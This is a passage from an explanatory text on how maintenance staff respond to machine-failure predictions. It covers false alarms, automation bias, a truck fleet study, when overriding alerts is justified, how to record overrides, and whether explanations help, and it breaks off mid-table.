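### Automation bias and the effect of repeated false alarms

Repeated false alarms can lead people to respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute the large number of false alarms in safety-related work to designers' preference for low thresholds, which miss fewer real problems. In the coolant pump example, where 15% of alerts are true, ten alerts in a row have about a 20% chance of all being false. After such a run, many technicians would stop taking the alerts seriously. But if nothing else has changed, the eleventh alert is as likely to be true as the first, and ignoring it still means an expected loss of about 7,700 euros.

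Automation bias is the opposite failing: following a system's output without enough checking, including when other evidence contradicts it. A technician might replace a healthy bearing because of an alert, or ignore a grinding pump because there was no alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research on the closely related problem of complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less than they should. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more of the automation's errors when it was less reliable, but they still caught fewer than when they did the task by hand.

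If a plant cuts its false alarms, staff may therefore take alerts seriously again but also stop checking them. One person can both undervalue predictions and fail to check them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

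A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A technician might notice a rising vibration trend, begin to suspect the bearing, and then receive an alert that the software derived from the same trend. The alert feels like a second opinion but adds little new evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, the effect of AI advice depends on how much new information it gives the person and how much the person misjudges that amount. Opening the housing to inspect the bearing would be far better confirmation than rereading the trend.

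### How truck technicians responded to alerts

Some of the best evidence on how professionals use failure predictions comes from trucks rather than factory machines. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied several hundred technicians who maintain trucks for an American consumer goods manufacturer. In March 2020 the company bought a tool that sends an alert when a component, such as a cylinder head, has a high risk of failing. Fleet managers labelled each type of alert as high or medium severity.

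The tool used only sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could already see. But each truck produced about 4,000 readings and ten fault codes a day, more than anyone could follow, and technicians reported that an extremely high share of the fault codes were false alarms.

Harris and Yellen compared the six months before the tool arrived with a 20-month period that began a year after it arrived. They had usable data on 530 trucks from the earlier period and 693 from the later one. They excluded scheduled maintenance so that they counted only repairs technicians had chosen to make.

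High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks without a breakdown. About 1.7% of trucks broke down in an average week, so roughly 14% of these alerts came before a breakdown, similar to the share in the pump example. The true risk was probably higher, because technicians will have prevented some breakdowns by acting on alerts.

Technicians might repair a truck because of the alert or because of the symptoms that triggered it. To separate the two, Harris and Yellen trained a model to estimate when the tool would have sent high-severity alerts before the company owned it. In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before. Once the tool was in use, the increase was 26.3 points in the weeks the same model identified. The alert therefore accounts for an estimated 18.0 points, which is large compared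 with the average weekly repair rate of 10.5%. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because the later increase was 19.7 points when the researchers used the tool's actual alerts. The matching figure for medium-severity alerts was 5.2 points.

Even so, technicians repaired just 36.6% of trucks in the week of a high-severity alert, and the fleet's overall results hardly moved.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
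|---|---|---|
| Trucks repaired per week | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Trucks breaking down per week | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Average recorded cost of a repair | $599 | $727 |

Neither the change in repairs nor the change in breakdowns was statistically significant. Given the reported margin of error, breakdowns could have fallen by a few per cent or risen by about half. The pandemic also began between the two periods. Repairs became more expensive, and workshops had about 12% more open jobs per truck. A manager looking only at the repair and breakdown figures might well have cancelled the contract, but a fair test has to separate technicians' beliefs about the risk from what a repair cost them.

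### Separating beliefs from costs

Harris and Yellen start from the same rule as in the pump example, with the technician's perceived risk in place of the true one. A technician repairs the truck when

perceived risk of breakdown > cost of repair ÷ cost of breakdown.

The burden of a repair includes fitting the job into a full workshop. The records show only whether the technician made the repair. If a truck with an alert stayed on the road, the technician may have thought the risk was low or may have had nowhere to put it.

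The way to distinguish these explanations is to find facts that affect one side of the comparison but not the other. Imagine two trucks with identical sensor readings and fault codes, one at a busy depot and one at a quiet depot. The perceived risk should be the same, so if technicians at the quiet depot repair more such trucks, the reason must be cost. Now imagine two equally busy depots, where one truck shows signs of overheating and the other doesn't. If technicians repair the overheating truck more often, that reveals what they believe about risk, once the researchers have allowed for some faults being more expensive to fix. In simplified form, the model is

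probability of repair = Λ(θ × [perceived risk − cost ratio]).

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The cost ratio is the average cost of a repair in those circumstances divided by the cost of a breakdown. θ measures how closely decisions follow the comparison, and it is low when unrecorded circumstances, such as a missing part, often determine the decision.

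The technicians' decisions show which trucks they thought were riskier, but not what percentages they had in mind. To get percentages, Harris and Yellen assume that the technicians were right about the average risk and thought at least one condition carried no risk.

The full model also allows for technicians looking ahead, since a truck that stays on the road this week can still go to the workshop next week. Because the model assumes that a repair resets the engine's condition, the researchers could estimate the value of waiting from how likely a repair was in the following week, without predicting thousands of future sensor readings.

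They estimated beliefs and costs separately for the periods before and after the tool was introduced. They then simulated 500,000 truck-years with each set of beliefs, keeping repair costs at their pre-tool level, so any difference in total cost comes from the change in beliefs.

### Why most of the value came from silence

Harris and Yellen measure the quality of beliefs by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correctly predicted breakdowns against false alarms at every possible threshold. AUC is the chance that the technician had rated a randomly chosen truck that broke down in a given week as riskier than a randomly chosen truck that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect foresight gives 1.

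Technicians' AUC rose from 0.598 without the tool to 0.704 with it, so they would have ranked such a pair correctly about 70% of the time instead of 60%. The researchers' own statistical model, trained on the same kind of data, reached 0.779. In the simulations, the share of weekly decisions that were mistaken fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Company staff considered $5,000 to $10,000 a reasonable range for the cost of a breakdown. At those costs, the better decisions saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, about 85% of what perfect knowledge of the risk would have saved. For 700 trucks, that is about $170,000 to $340,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool.

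The model also suggests that many of the alerts were rightly ignored. In the later period, a repair was worthwhile on average only when the risk exceeded about 11.5%. This threshold varied a great deal with circumstances, so a risk of 14% or somewhat more would often have been too low to justify taking a truck off the road.

At the lower breakdown cost, repair costs fell by about $300 and breakdown costs rose by $60. The extra $60 equals roughly one additional breakdown a year for every 80 trucks. The company had bought the tool to catch breakdowns, but in the simulation it saved money by preventing repairs.

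Harris and Yellen infer that technicians gained most from the absence of an alert, even though a truck without a high-severity alert was only slightly less likely to break down that week than the average truck (about 1.4% compared with 1.7%, by their figures). Before they had the tool, technicians overestimated the risk by ten points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks. A technician who sees a string of fault codes and puts the risk at 12% has good reason to repair the truck if the threshold for repair is 9%. If the lack of an alert brings that estimate down to 2%, the truck stays on the road. With the tool, these expensive overestimates almost disappeared.

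The gain thus came more from reliance on the absence of alerts than from compliance with alerts. A factory that judges its system by counting the failures its alerts caught could miss most of this benefit. It could also overlook the danger, because relying on the absence of alerts is only as safe as the system's coverage of possible faults.

### Incentives and assumptions in the truck study

The company had a history of giving awards to technicians whose vehicles did well, though Harris and Yellen had no details of the schemes. They suggest that a cautious technician may repair too much for fear of blame, and that the lack of an alert may give "cover" if the truck then breaks down. This matters for accountability because the technician would be making fewer repairs without knowing any more about the engine.

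Fear of blame that depends on whether there was an alert would also be a problem for the estimates. Apart from differences in repair bills, the model treats responses to engine data as beliefs about risk, so this fear would look like better knowledge. The company might still save money, but for a different reason.

Another assumption is that technicians knew nothing about breakdown risk that was missing from the data. This is doubtful if drivers tell them about odd noises, and it would be even more doubtful in a factory, where the operator stands next to the machine all day. The model also gives every breakdown the same cost. Fleet managers told the researchers that neither they nor the technicians considered differences in cost, but a factory planner would be making a serious mistake by treating a spare fan and the only coolant pump alike.

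The study had no comparison group of technicians working without the tool in the later period, so if technicians became better at judging engines for some other reason, the improvement would be attributed to the tool. The steady repair rate is also slightly puzzling, because higher repair costs and fewer needless repairs should both have reduced it. A possible explanation is that the estimated repair costs also became more variable, so there were probably more weeks when a repair was unusually cheap or convenient. The simulated costs include such unrecorded circumstances, so the company's accounts would not show the full saving.

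The main result does not seem to depend on one statistical method. Yellen's 2023 MIT thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization and Labor Economics*, reports an earlier version of the study that used a neural network to estimate beliefs. In that version, the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs, and all the gain again came from lower repair costs. Harris (2025) lists the study as a working paper with the new title *Human Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*. The finding still needs to be tested in another company, preferably one with fixed machines.

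### Why agreement does not measure appropriate use

Appropriate use means following a prediction when that lowers expected cost and harm, and declining it otherwise. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers often measure appropriate use by how often people agree with an AI system and follow its advice. Plants may be tempted to do the same because maintenance software can easily count accepted alerts.

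In a hypothetical example, three technicians each receive ten alerts on old pumps and ten on new pumps. About half of the alerts on old pumps are true, compared with about 2% of those on new pumps. As before, a repair costs 2,000 euros and a failure costs 50,000.

| Technician's policy | Agreement with alerts | Repairs | Expected cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every pump | 100% | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
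| Repair only old pumps | 50% | €20,000 | €9,000 | €29,000 |
| Repair only new pumps | 50% | €20,000 | €243,000 | €263,000 |

The best and worst of the three technicians have the same agreement rate, and the one who always agrees with the alerts is not the best. A manager who rewarded agreement would be paying for needless repairs, and setting a target for rejecting alerts would be no better.

Benk and Sokol also argue that calibrating trust makes sense only where the options are fixed and somebody can establish the right answer. A bearing alert meets these conditions only in part. The bearing either would or would not have failed this week, but a good planner may think of an option that nobody listed, such as running the pump at a lower speed until Saturday. A count of accepted and rejected alerts would not record that decision.

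### Finding out whether an early repair was necessary

Once a technician has replaced a part, it is usually impossible to tell whether it would have failed. The machines left running are also an unrepresentative sample, because technicians choose which ones to repair. Suppose that 40 of 100 alerts are true, and that skilled technicians repair 50 of the machines, including 35 of the 40 that would have failed. Of the 50 machines they leave running, five fail. A manager who looks only at those 50 will conclude that 10% of alerts are true instead of 40%, and may raise the alert threshold, even though the rate is low only because the technicians repaired most of the machines that would have failed. Harris and Yellen faced the same difficulty, and could test technicians' beliefs only on trucks that had not been repaired.

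Bail decisions have a similar gap, since nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for judging overrides despite this gap. A plant could try something similar if alerts reach its crews roughly at random and some crews repair more readily than others. The machines that a reluctant crew leaves running suggest what would have happened to similar machines that a more willing crew repaired.

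Examining removed parts, as Tinga recommends, is simpler. It works best if the plant decides beforehand what counts as a failing bearing, and if the inspector doesn't know which bearings had alerts. The inspector should also see some bearings that the plant replaced on schedule without an alert. If half of those have pits similar to the ones in bearings with alerts, a pit is weak evidence that an alert was right. Running a few removed bearings to failure on a test rig would reveal more, though the load on a rig may differ from that in the plant.

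Harris and Yellen worked out where alerts would have appeared before the tool existed. A plant can do the same by running stored sensor readings through a new model. Nobody saw these alerts at the time, so they could not have changed the outcomes, but repairs that technicians made for other reasons still hide some failures.

A more direct method is to choose at random whether to repair a machine or wait. When the risk is close to the threshold, repairing and waiting cost about the same on average, so a random choice costs the plant very little. Over time, the plant learns from the machines it leaves running how often such alerts are correct. The plant should exclude any machine whose failure could injure someone, and a named manager should approve the scheme, because some of the machines left running will fail.

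A plant can test whether the system as a whole is worth having by introducing it in stages. It randomly chooses which production lines get the alerts now and which get them six months later, and compares the two groups' costs over the same weeks. A shock such as the pandemic affects both groups, so it is much less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the system.

People carry habits and workloads from one machine to another, which makes a prediction tool difficult to evaluate. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) use several models of human decision-making to show that how a person handles one case can depend on other cases, which breaks an assumption behind ordinary trials. For example, a technician who covers two lines may neglect the line without alerts because the other keeps producing them, which would make the tool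 look better than it is. Introducing the tool crew by crew or plant by plant reduces this problem.

Failures are also too rare for a quick answer. If 1.4% of machines fail each week, reliably detecting a one-quarter drop in that rate takes about 15,000 machine-weeks in each group. A plant with 100 machines would need about six years, and would probably have replaced the software by then. It would do better to pool its results with other plants, or to compare something more frequent, such as how many inspections find a healthy machine.

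## Overrides and when they are justified

An override is a decision to depart from a system's recommendation, made by someone with the authority to do so. An alert that nobody reads has not been overridden, and an operator who mutes one without permission is breaking a rule, not overriding the system. Maintenance software may still record all of these as "no action taken". A technician who opens a coolant pump after an alert and finds a healthy bearing hasn't overridden the alert either, because an alert is a reason to check the pump and the technician did so.

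Overrides differ in how many later decisions they affect.

| Form | Example on the coolant pump | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the alert | The planner closes it and orders no work | One alert |
| Delaying the repair | The planner moves it from Thursday to Saturday | One repair, at the risk of a failure in between |
| Substituting a smaller job | The technician greases the bearing instead of replacing it | One repair, and perhaps the next few readings |
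| Silencing the alert | The operator mutes the pump's alerts for a week | Every alert on that pump until the mute ends |
| Changing the threshold | The reliability engineer raises it to get fewer alerts | Every machine that shares the threshold |
| Repairing without an alert | The technician replaces a bearing that the model scores as healthy | One repair, and the evidence of whether it was needed |

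Silencing an alert and raising a threshold are the hardest to justify, because they apply to alerts that nobody has seen yet. In the earlier example with three thresholds, moving from the middle setting to the high one raised the number of misses from one to four. A mute should therefore end automatically after a few days. Greasing can also be riskier than it looks, since fresh grease may temporarily quieten a damaged bearing and bring its score back below the threshold.

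### Judging an override by what people knew

An override is justified if, given the information available at the time, it had a lower expected cost and risked less harm than following the system. That information includes anything the person could easily have checked. A planner who rejects a pump alert because the bearing is "probably fine" has a weak defence if a 200-euro inspection would have shown whether it was.

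As with repairs, the outcome is a poor guide to whether an override was justified. If a planner rejects, for no reason, an alert that a pump has a 15% chance of failing within the week, the pump will still keep running about 85% of the time. A manager who judges by results will therefore approve of most unjustified rejections.

The plant's maximum risk for failures that could injure someone still applies, however much an override would save.

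People override predictions because they know something the model doesn't, weigh the costs differently, are under pressure to keep producing, or distrust algorithms in general. A person may have several of these reasons for the same override, and none of them determines whether it was justified.

### Knowledge the model lacks

Suppose an alert on the pump comes the day after a contractor remounted its vibration sensor, and the model has no record of this work. If remounting raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 60% and leaves the hit rate at 90%, the chance that the alert is true falls from 15% to about 1.5%. That is below the 4% threshold for a repair, so a planner who knows about the remounting is right to refuse one. But it is above 0.4%, the point at which an inspection is worth its cost, so the planner would not be justified in closing the alert without an inspection.

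Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software recommends a box for each order. They call it an "information deviation" when a worker knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. For example, the algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended (*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, 2022).

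A technician's knowledge can also justify work on a pump without an alert. Such a pump has about a 0.1% chance of failure, so evidence must raise that chance about fourfold to justify an inspection, and about fortyfold to justify replacing the bearing without inspecting it first. If a hot housing is ten times as common on failing pumps as on healthy ones, a technician who notices one should inspect the pump before deciding whether to replace the bearing. The evidence must also be new to the model. A faint rattle may not qualify, because it may reflect vibration that the model has already scored as normal.

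Jaxson O'Brien, a maintenance supervisor at a Montana refinery, told an industry meeting in 2025 about a compressor that had deteriorated while its vibration and performance data suggested it was running normally. A seemingly minor problem turned into a long overhaul when the team found hidden damage. According to BIC Magazine, O'Brien thought a deeper inspection might have revealed the damage earlier. This is probably true, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. Whether the team should have opened the compressor earlier depends on how many healthy compressors they would have opened on similar grounds, and the story doesn't include those.

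### A different view of the costs

A planner may accept the model's risk estimate and still reject the repair. Suppose the plant has installed a standby pump since somebody entered the costs in the software, and nobody can inspect the bearing without dismantling the main pump. A failure now costs 4,000 euros if the standby starts and the usual 50,000 if it doesn't.

If the standby fails to start one time in ten, a failure costs 8,600 euros on average. The threshold for a 2,000-euro repair rises to about 23%, so the planner is right to leave the pump running at 15%. If the standby fails to start one time in three, a failure costs about 19,300 euros, the threshold is about 10%, and the planner is wrong. The break-even point is about one failed start in five. A planner who has never tested the standby doesn't know whether it fails more or less often than that. Running it for a few minutes would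 be a cheap way to get some idea.

If the planner is right, the same reasoning applies to every later alert on this pump. The reliability engineer should correct the cost in the software so that nobody has to override the same recommendation each month.

Disagreements about cost are harder to resolve when the person deciding bears only some of the consequences. Alibaba's packers sometimes chose larger boxes than the software recommended. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* reports a hypothesis that they did so to save themselves effort, at the expense of time and money. Effort matters, and software that leaves it out is incomplete. But a technician who greases a bearing to avoid spending an hour in an awkward position replacing it is ignoring the 50,000 euros at stake for the plant.

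### Production pressure

Suppose the alert comes on Thursday, an order is due on Friday, and the production manager asks the planner to wait for Saturday's planned stop. With the costs used earlier, waiting until Saturday is too risky, so the planner should refuse.

Now suppose that stopping on Thursday would make the order late and incur a contractual penalty of 3,000 euros. Repairing on Thursday would then cost 5,000 euros in total, compared with 800 on Saturday. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk of failure is below about 8%, even if a failure would also make the order late. The risk over the two days is about 4.3%, so the delay is justified.

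A planner may feel the same pressure to delay maintenance whether the manager wants to avoid a penalty or meet a weekly target. But the plant pays the penalty, while a missed target may hurt only the manager. The planner can ask what the delay would save, and a manager with a good case should be able to answer in euros. If both delays are recorded as "production reasons", nobody can tell them apart later.

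*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of data from a large retailer, finds that managers' overrides of forecasts can harm results when stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives influence the managers.

A recent dispute at Amazon shows how hard it is to tell whether managers override software because of pressure or because of what they know about the work. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider, describes warehouse managers bypassing software that recommends where staff should work. Some wanted to keep more people in their own areas, either to protect productivity there or because they believed the work needed more people than the software recommended. Amazon disputes the report's premise, saying the software is on trial in a small number of American warehouses and managers still make the final staffing decisions.

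### Distrust of algorithms

A technician who has opened four healthy pumps this month after alerts may reject the fifth alert because "the software is always wrong". If four false alarms in a row are normal for the model, the technician has learned almost nothing about the model from them.

A long enough run of false alarms would justify distrusting the sensor. Suppose the technician starts by thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that the sensor is faulty, so that a pump with an alert has only the ordinary 1% chance of failing. It would take 23 false alarms in a row, each confirmed by inspection, to bring the chance of failure after the next alert below the 4% threshold for a repair. Even then, an inspection would be worth its cost, and the technician should also ask someone to test the sensor.

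A technician who dislikes software can also make the right decision by accident. Less than 2% of alerts on the newer pumps are true, so a technician who refuses every repair on principle makes the same choice there as one who has worked out the odds. A reviewer could tell them apart only by looking at their decisions on the older pumps.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. If technicians react the same way, a maintenance model is at a severe disadvantage, since most of its alerts can be false even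 when it is working well.

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and this improved their own forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) also cites the finding that some control can reduce aversion. The 2018 experiments used forecasting tasks with little at stake, and a planner with twenty years' experience might not be satisfied with a small adjustment.

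Aversion to algorithms may also be partly a preference for one's own opinion. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* cites a 2019 finding that people, and experts in particular, tended to follow their own judgement rather than advice from an algorithm or another person. An expert who would also have ignored a colleague doesn't distrust software in particular, so a better-designed screen may not help much.

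In maintenance, slight control might mean letting the planner move a proposed repair by one day. For the pump, a day's delay adds about 1,000 euros in expected losses, while rejecting a 15% alert whose stated probability is accurate costs about 5,700 euros more than repairing. Allowing delays would therefore save money if it prevented at least one rejection for every five or so delays. No published experiment has established that ratio for a factory, but a plant could estimate it from its own records.

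### The Eindhoven studies of maintenance staff

Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde, Basten and colleagues (2022) at Eindhoven University of Technology studied why maintenance staff reject predictions. In *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, they reviewed work on how people come to accept predictive maintenance systems. They organised it with the Smith–Carayon model, which describes how tasks, technology and the organisation fit around the person at the centre of the workplace. They used the literature to derive ten propositions about how people make decisions with predictive maintenance, then interviewed six experts from universities and industry to check whether each was relevant.

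They concluded that four factors help people adopt these systems: trust in both the model and the people who built it, control over the decision, enough mental capacity to deal with the advice, and an organisation that gives the decision to the right people.

A manager who blames rejected alerts on distrust can easily overlook the last two factors. A planner with forty open alerts may reject one for lack of time to think about it, and a technician who knows the pump well may have no say in when it stops. But six experts can confirm only that a proposition matches their experience, not how much any factor changes what people do. The four factors also concern whether staff accept predictions, and accepting more predictions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

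Van Oudenhoven, in *Behavioral Maintenance Management*, describes a further study based on interviews at a private company, where only planners decide on maintenance plans, and a public company, where technicians can too. The interviewees described the decision-support software they already used and how they would respond to a more advanced predictive system, so that the researchers could identify their motives for accepting or rejecting it.

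It is sensible to include both jobs, because technicians tend to know more about the machine and planners more about the schedule, so they may override for different reasons. However, the companies differ in ownership as well as in who decides, so it is hard to attribute any difference between them to the job. People also don't always predict accurately how they will treat a system they haven't used.

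The project, which led to the dissertation *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance* (2025), also included plans for experiments that would vary how much control people have and the wording of the software's advice. The researchers would then measure how often people accept the advice and how good their decisions are. The experiments were to begin online, and the researchers hoped to continue with industrial partners.

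Giving planners more control could make them accept more alerts but lead to worse maintenance results, so it is important to measure both. For example, planners who may postpone any repair by a month might accept every alert and still let the bearing fail. Firmer wording carries a similar risk. Planners may agree more often with "replace the bearing now" than with "15% chance of failure this week", even though the firmer wording gives them no better reason to agree.

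The setting also limits how far the work applies to factories. Partners in the wider research programme, PrimaVera, included the Dutch railways, the navy and a regional water board, according to the University of Twente's *Predictive Maintenance for Very Effective Asset Management*. Such large public organisations may give their planners more time and discretion than a small factory can.

### Whether overrides improve results

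The best field evidence on whether overrides help comes from outside maintenance. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. They found that the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions overall, but that merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones.

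A likely explanation is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers are buying it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* supports this. Managers at the retailer it studied improved forecasts by selectively overriding models when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. If the same is true of machines, staff should have more freedom to override predictions on a newly installed press than on pumps with years of recorded failures. However, stocking car parts is only loosely similar to repairing pumps, and maintenance mistakes can endanger people in a way that ordering too few brake discs does not.

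Other studies also give reasons for caution about overrides. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic restocking, found that store managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. Maintenance planners could easily do the same, delaying repairs after alerts and ordering unnecessary ones elsewhere. In the study of bail decisions by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Technicians have an advantage over judges, however, because they can open a pump and inspect it.

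Some evidence also supports overrides. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* describes research on a child maltreatment hotline, where staff were more likely to override the system's recommendation when it was mistaken. When the truck technicians in the previous section left a truck on the road despite an alert, the decision was often reasonable because the repair would have cost too much.

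The average effect of overrides is therefore not a good basis for banning them. A plant would learn more by comparing overrides by cause and machine type, since rejections based on a known sensor fault may save money, while delays for production reasons may lose it. Experiments can help with this, as when Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando to measure how managers' changes to automatically set prices affected the company's performance.

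### What an override record should contain

A useful record allows someone else to apply the test of a justified override months later. The person who decides should complete most of it at the time, because memories of how risky the pump seemed are likely to change once it has failed. This is a possible record for the Thursday alert with the late-delivery penalty:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Coolant pump, 15% chance of failure within a week, Thursday 08:10, with the model version and threshold |
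| Decision | Replace the bearing on Saturday at 06:00 instead of today |
| Person and authority | Maintenance planner, who may delay a repair by up to three days |
| Reason | Stopping today makes an order late, with a 3,000-euro penalty |
| Checks | Second vibration reading unchanged, bearing not inspected |
| When to act sooner | Stop the pump if vibration rises by another 20% |
| Finding, added later | Pit in the outer ring of the removed bearing |

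The entry for checks is probably the most important for improving the model, because it separates what someone saw from what they assumed. The condition for acting sooner matters most for safety, because without it a two-day delay can become a two-week delay that nobody decided on.

Few people will fill in seven fields for every alert on a cheap fan. The software can record the prediction, the time and the person automatically, so staff only have to enter a reason and note any checks. A menu of reasons saves time, but it needs to include production pressure, and staff need to be able to choose that option safely. If they expect managers to use the records to monitor or blame them, they may choose "false alarm" instead.

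### Using overrides to improve the model

The simplest way to use these records is to look for reasons that recur. If technicians reject six alerts in a month because someone had changed the pump's speed, the engineer can add speed to the model's data. Problems the model missed can be just as useful. Mark Sannes, who leads analytics and monitoring at the refining company Flint Hills Resources, said at the meeting where O'Brien spoke that his team includes root cause analysis in its monitoring. According to BIC Magazine, the team sometimes finds that no model covered the problem, or that a model's limits were too loose, and then adds or adjusts one.

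Staff can also add their knowledge to a model more directly. Nikitin and Kaski (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, built a system that predicts faults in office computers and servers. When an expert finds a wrong prediction, the system prompts them for the rule they would have used. The experts write rules in ordinary language, and the researchers translate them into code. A rule might give a computer with certain warnings a score of 1, meaning someone should examine it immediately, or 0.5 if there is too little information to tell.

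The system then combines the two sources:

combined score = α × model's score + (1 − α) × score from experts' rules.

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the model gets. Each rule counts for more when the new case resembles the one that prompted it. Suppose a technician's rule puts the pump's risk at 2% after a change of speed and the model puts it at 15%. If the two have equal weight, the combined score is 8.5%. Nikitin and Kaski warn that this score is useful for ranking machines but isn't a calibrated probability. The plant could therefore use it to decide which pump to inspect first, but shouldn't compare it with the 4% repair threshold.

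They also check whether a rule from one organisation improves predictions on another's past data before using it there. This is a good safeguard against one technician's mistaken hunch becoming company-wide policy. The check is easier with computers than with pumps because their system defines a fault by counting later errors and warnings, which computers log automatically. Pump records seldom show so clearly whether a fault occurred.

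Another approach, proposed in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, is to feed the model the size of a person's adjustment rather than the person's own forecast. This can improve the model even if the person is less accurate than the model overall. For example, a planner who always overstates the risk may still raise the estimate most for the pumps that really are at risk of failing.

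Software can also anticipate overrides. Alibaba's packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, then changed the recommendation for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. Maintenance software could similarly propose Saturday for a repair that planners always move to Saturday, if the risk is acceptable. But if planners move repairs because the production manager pressures them, software that learns from their choices will recommend dates that reflect that pressure.

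### When a rejected alert is logged as a false alarm

Suppose the software sends 100 alerts about pumps, of which 15 are true. Technicians inspect 20 of the pumps, chosen at random, and find three failing bearings. They reject the other 80 alerts without inspecting the pumps, and the software records every rejection as a false alarm.

In the log, only 3% of alerts now appear to be true, although the inspections indicate 15%. Because 3% is below the 4% threshold for a repair, an engineer who relies on the log will conclude that the technicians were right to ignore the alerts. A model retrained on these records will treat the vibration patterns of about 12 failing pumps as harmless and give similar pumps lower scores. Fewer alerts will then lead to fewer inspections, which makes the mistake harder to discover.

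Breakdowns should expose some of the error, but only if someone connects each one with an alert that a technician closed days earlier. If the crew routinely replaces the bearing at a planned stop before it fails, no breakdown will show that the log is wrong. More generally, Akkermans, Basten and colleagues (2024), in a study published through PrimaVera, found that both too much and too little periodic maintenance can make it harder to use failure data to train prediction models.

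Factories should record "fault found", "no fault found" and "not inspected" as separate results, and never count an uninspected alert as false. If technicians choose to open the pumps that seem most likely to be faulty, the share of true alerts among those inspected will be higher than the share among all alerts.

A plant can correct for this by inspecting a random sample of rejected alerts. If 15% of those alerts are true, 20 inspections have less than a 4% chance of finding no failing bearings. They would cost 4,000 euros and find about three failing pumps, so they would easily pay for themselves. If the inspections find nothing, the technicians probably had good reasons for at least some of their rejections, and the engineer should ask what they were.

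Forcing factory staff to follow every recommendation would not solve the problem, because replacing every bearing after an alert would again hide which ones would have failed. According to IT之家, an internal Amazon document states that the company cannot truly measure its staffing algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. That may be reasonable for staffing, where a manager can see at the end of the shift whether there were enough people.

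## Whether explanations help people judge a prediction

Random inspections show how often staff reject true alerts, but only after they have rejected them. An explanation is meant to help staff while they are still deciding, by showing why the model predicts that a particular pump will fail. It might list the sensor readings that raised the score, but it doesn't change the prediction.

The usual argument for explanations is that people can compare the model's reasons with what they know about the machine, then follow the prediction if the reasons fit and reject it if they don't. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* and draw two testable claims from it. Experts who see explanations should follow accurate predictions more often and overrule wrong ones more often.

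The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: the explanation describes what the model really did, the reader has relevant information that the model lacks, and wrong predictions tend to come with reasons that look wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor test of the argument because people who accept a good model's predictions more often will score better, even if they are no better at judging which ones are right.

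For the coolant pump, explanations save money only if planners reject very few true alerts along with the false alarms. Of 100 alerts, about 15 are true. Suppose explanations lead planners to reject half of the 85 false alarms, and that the only choices are to repair the pump or leave it alone. The plant then saves about 85,000 euros in needless repairs. But each true alert that the planners also reject costs 48,000 euros more than a repair would have, so one such mistake cancels over half the saving and two result in a net loss.

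### Five ways to explain one alert

Suppose the model predicts a 15% chance that the pump will fail this week, compared with 1% for an average pump. The readings in this table are invented.

| Kind of explanation | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Vibration adds 9 points to the risk and temperature adds 5 |
| Decision rule | If vibration is above 6 mm/s and the bearing is above 70°C, send an alert |
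| Comparison with normal values | Vibration is 7 mm/s, and is normally 2 to 4 at this speed |
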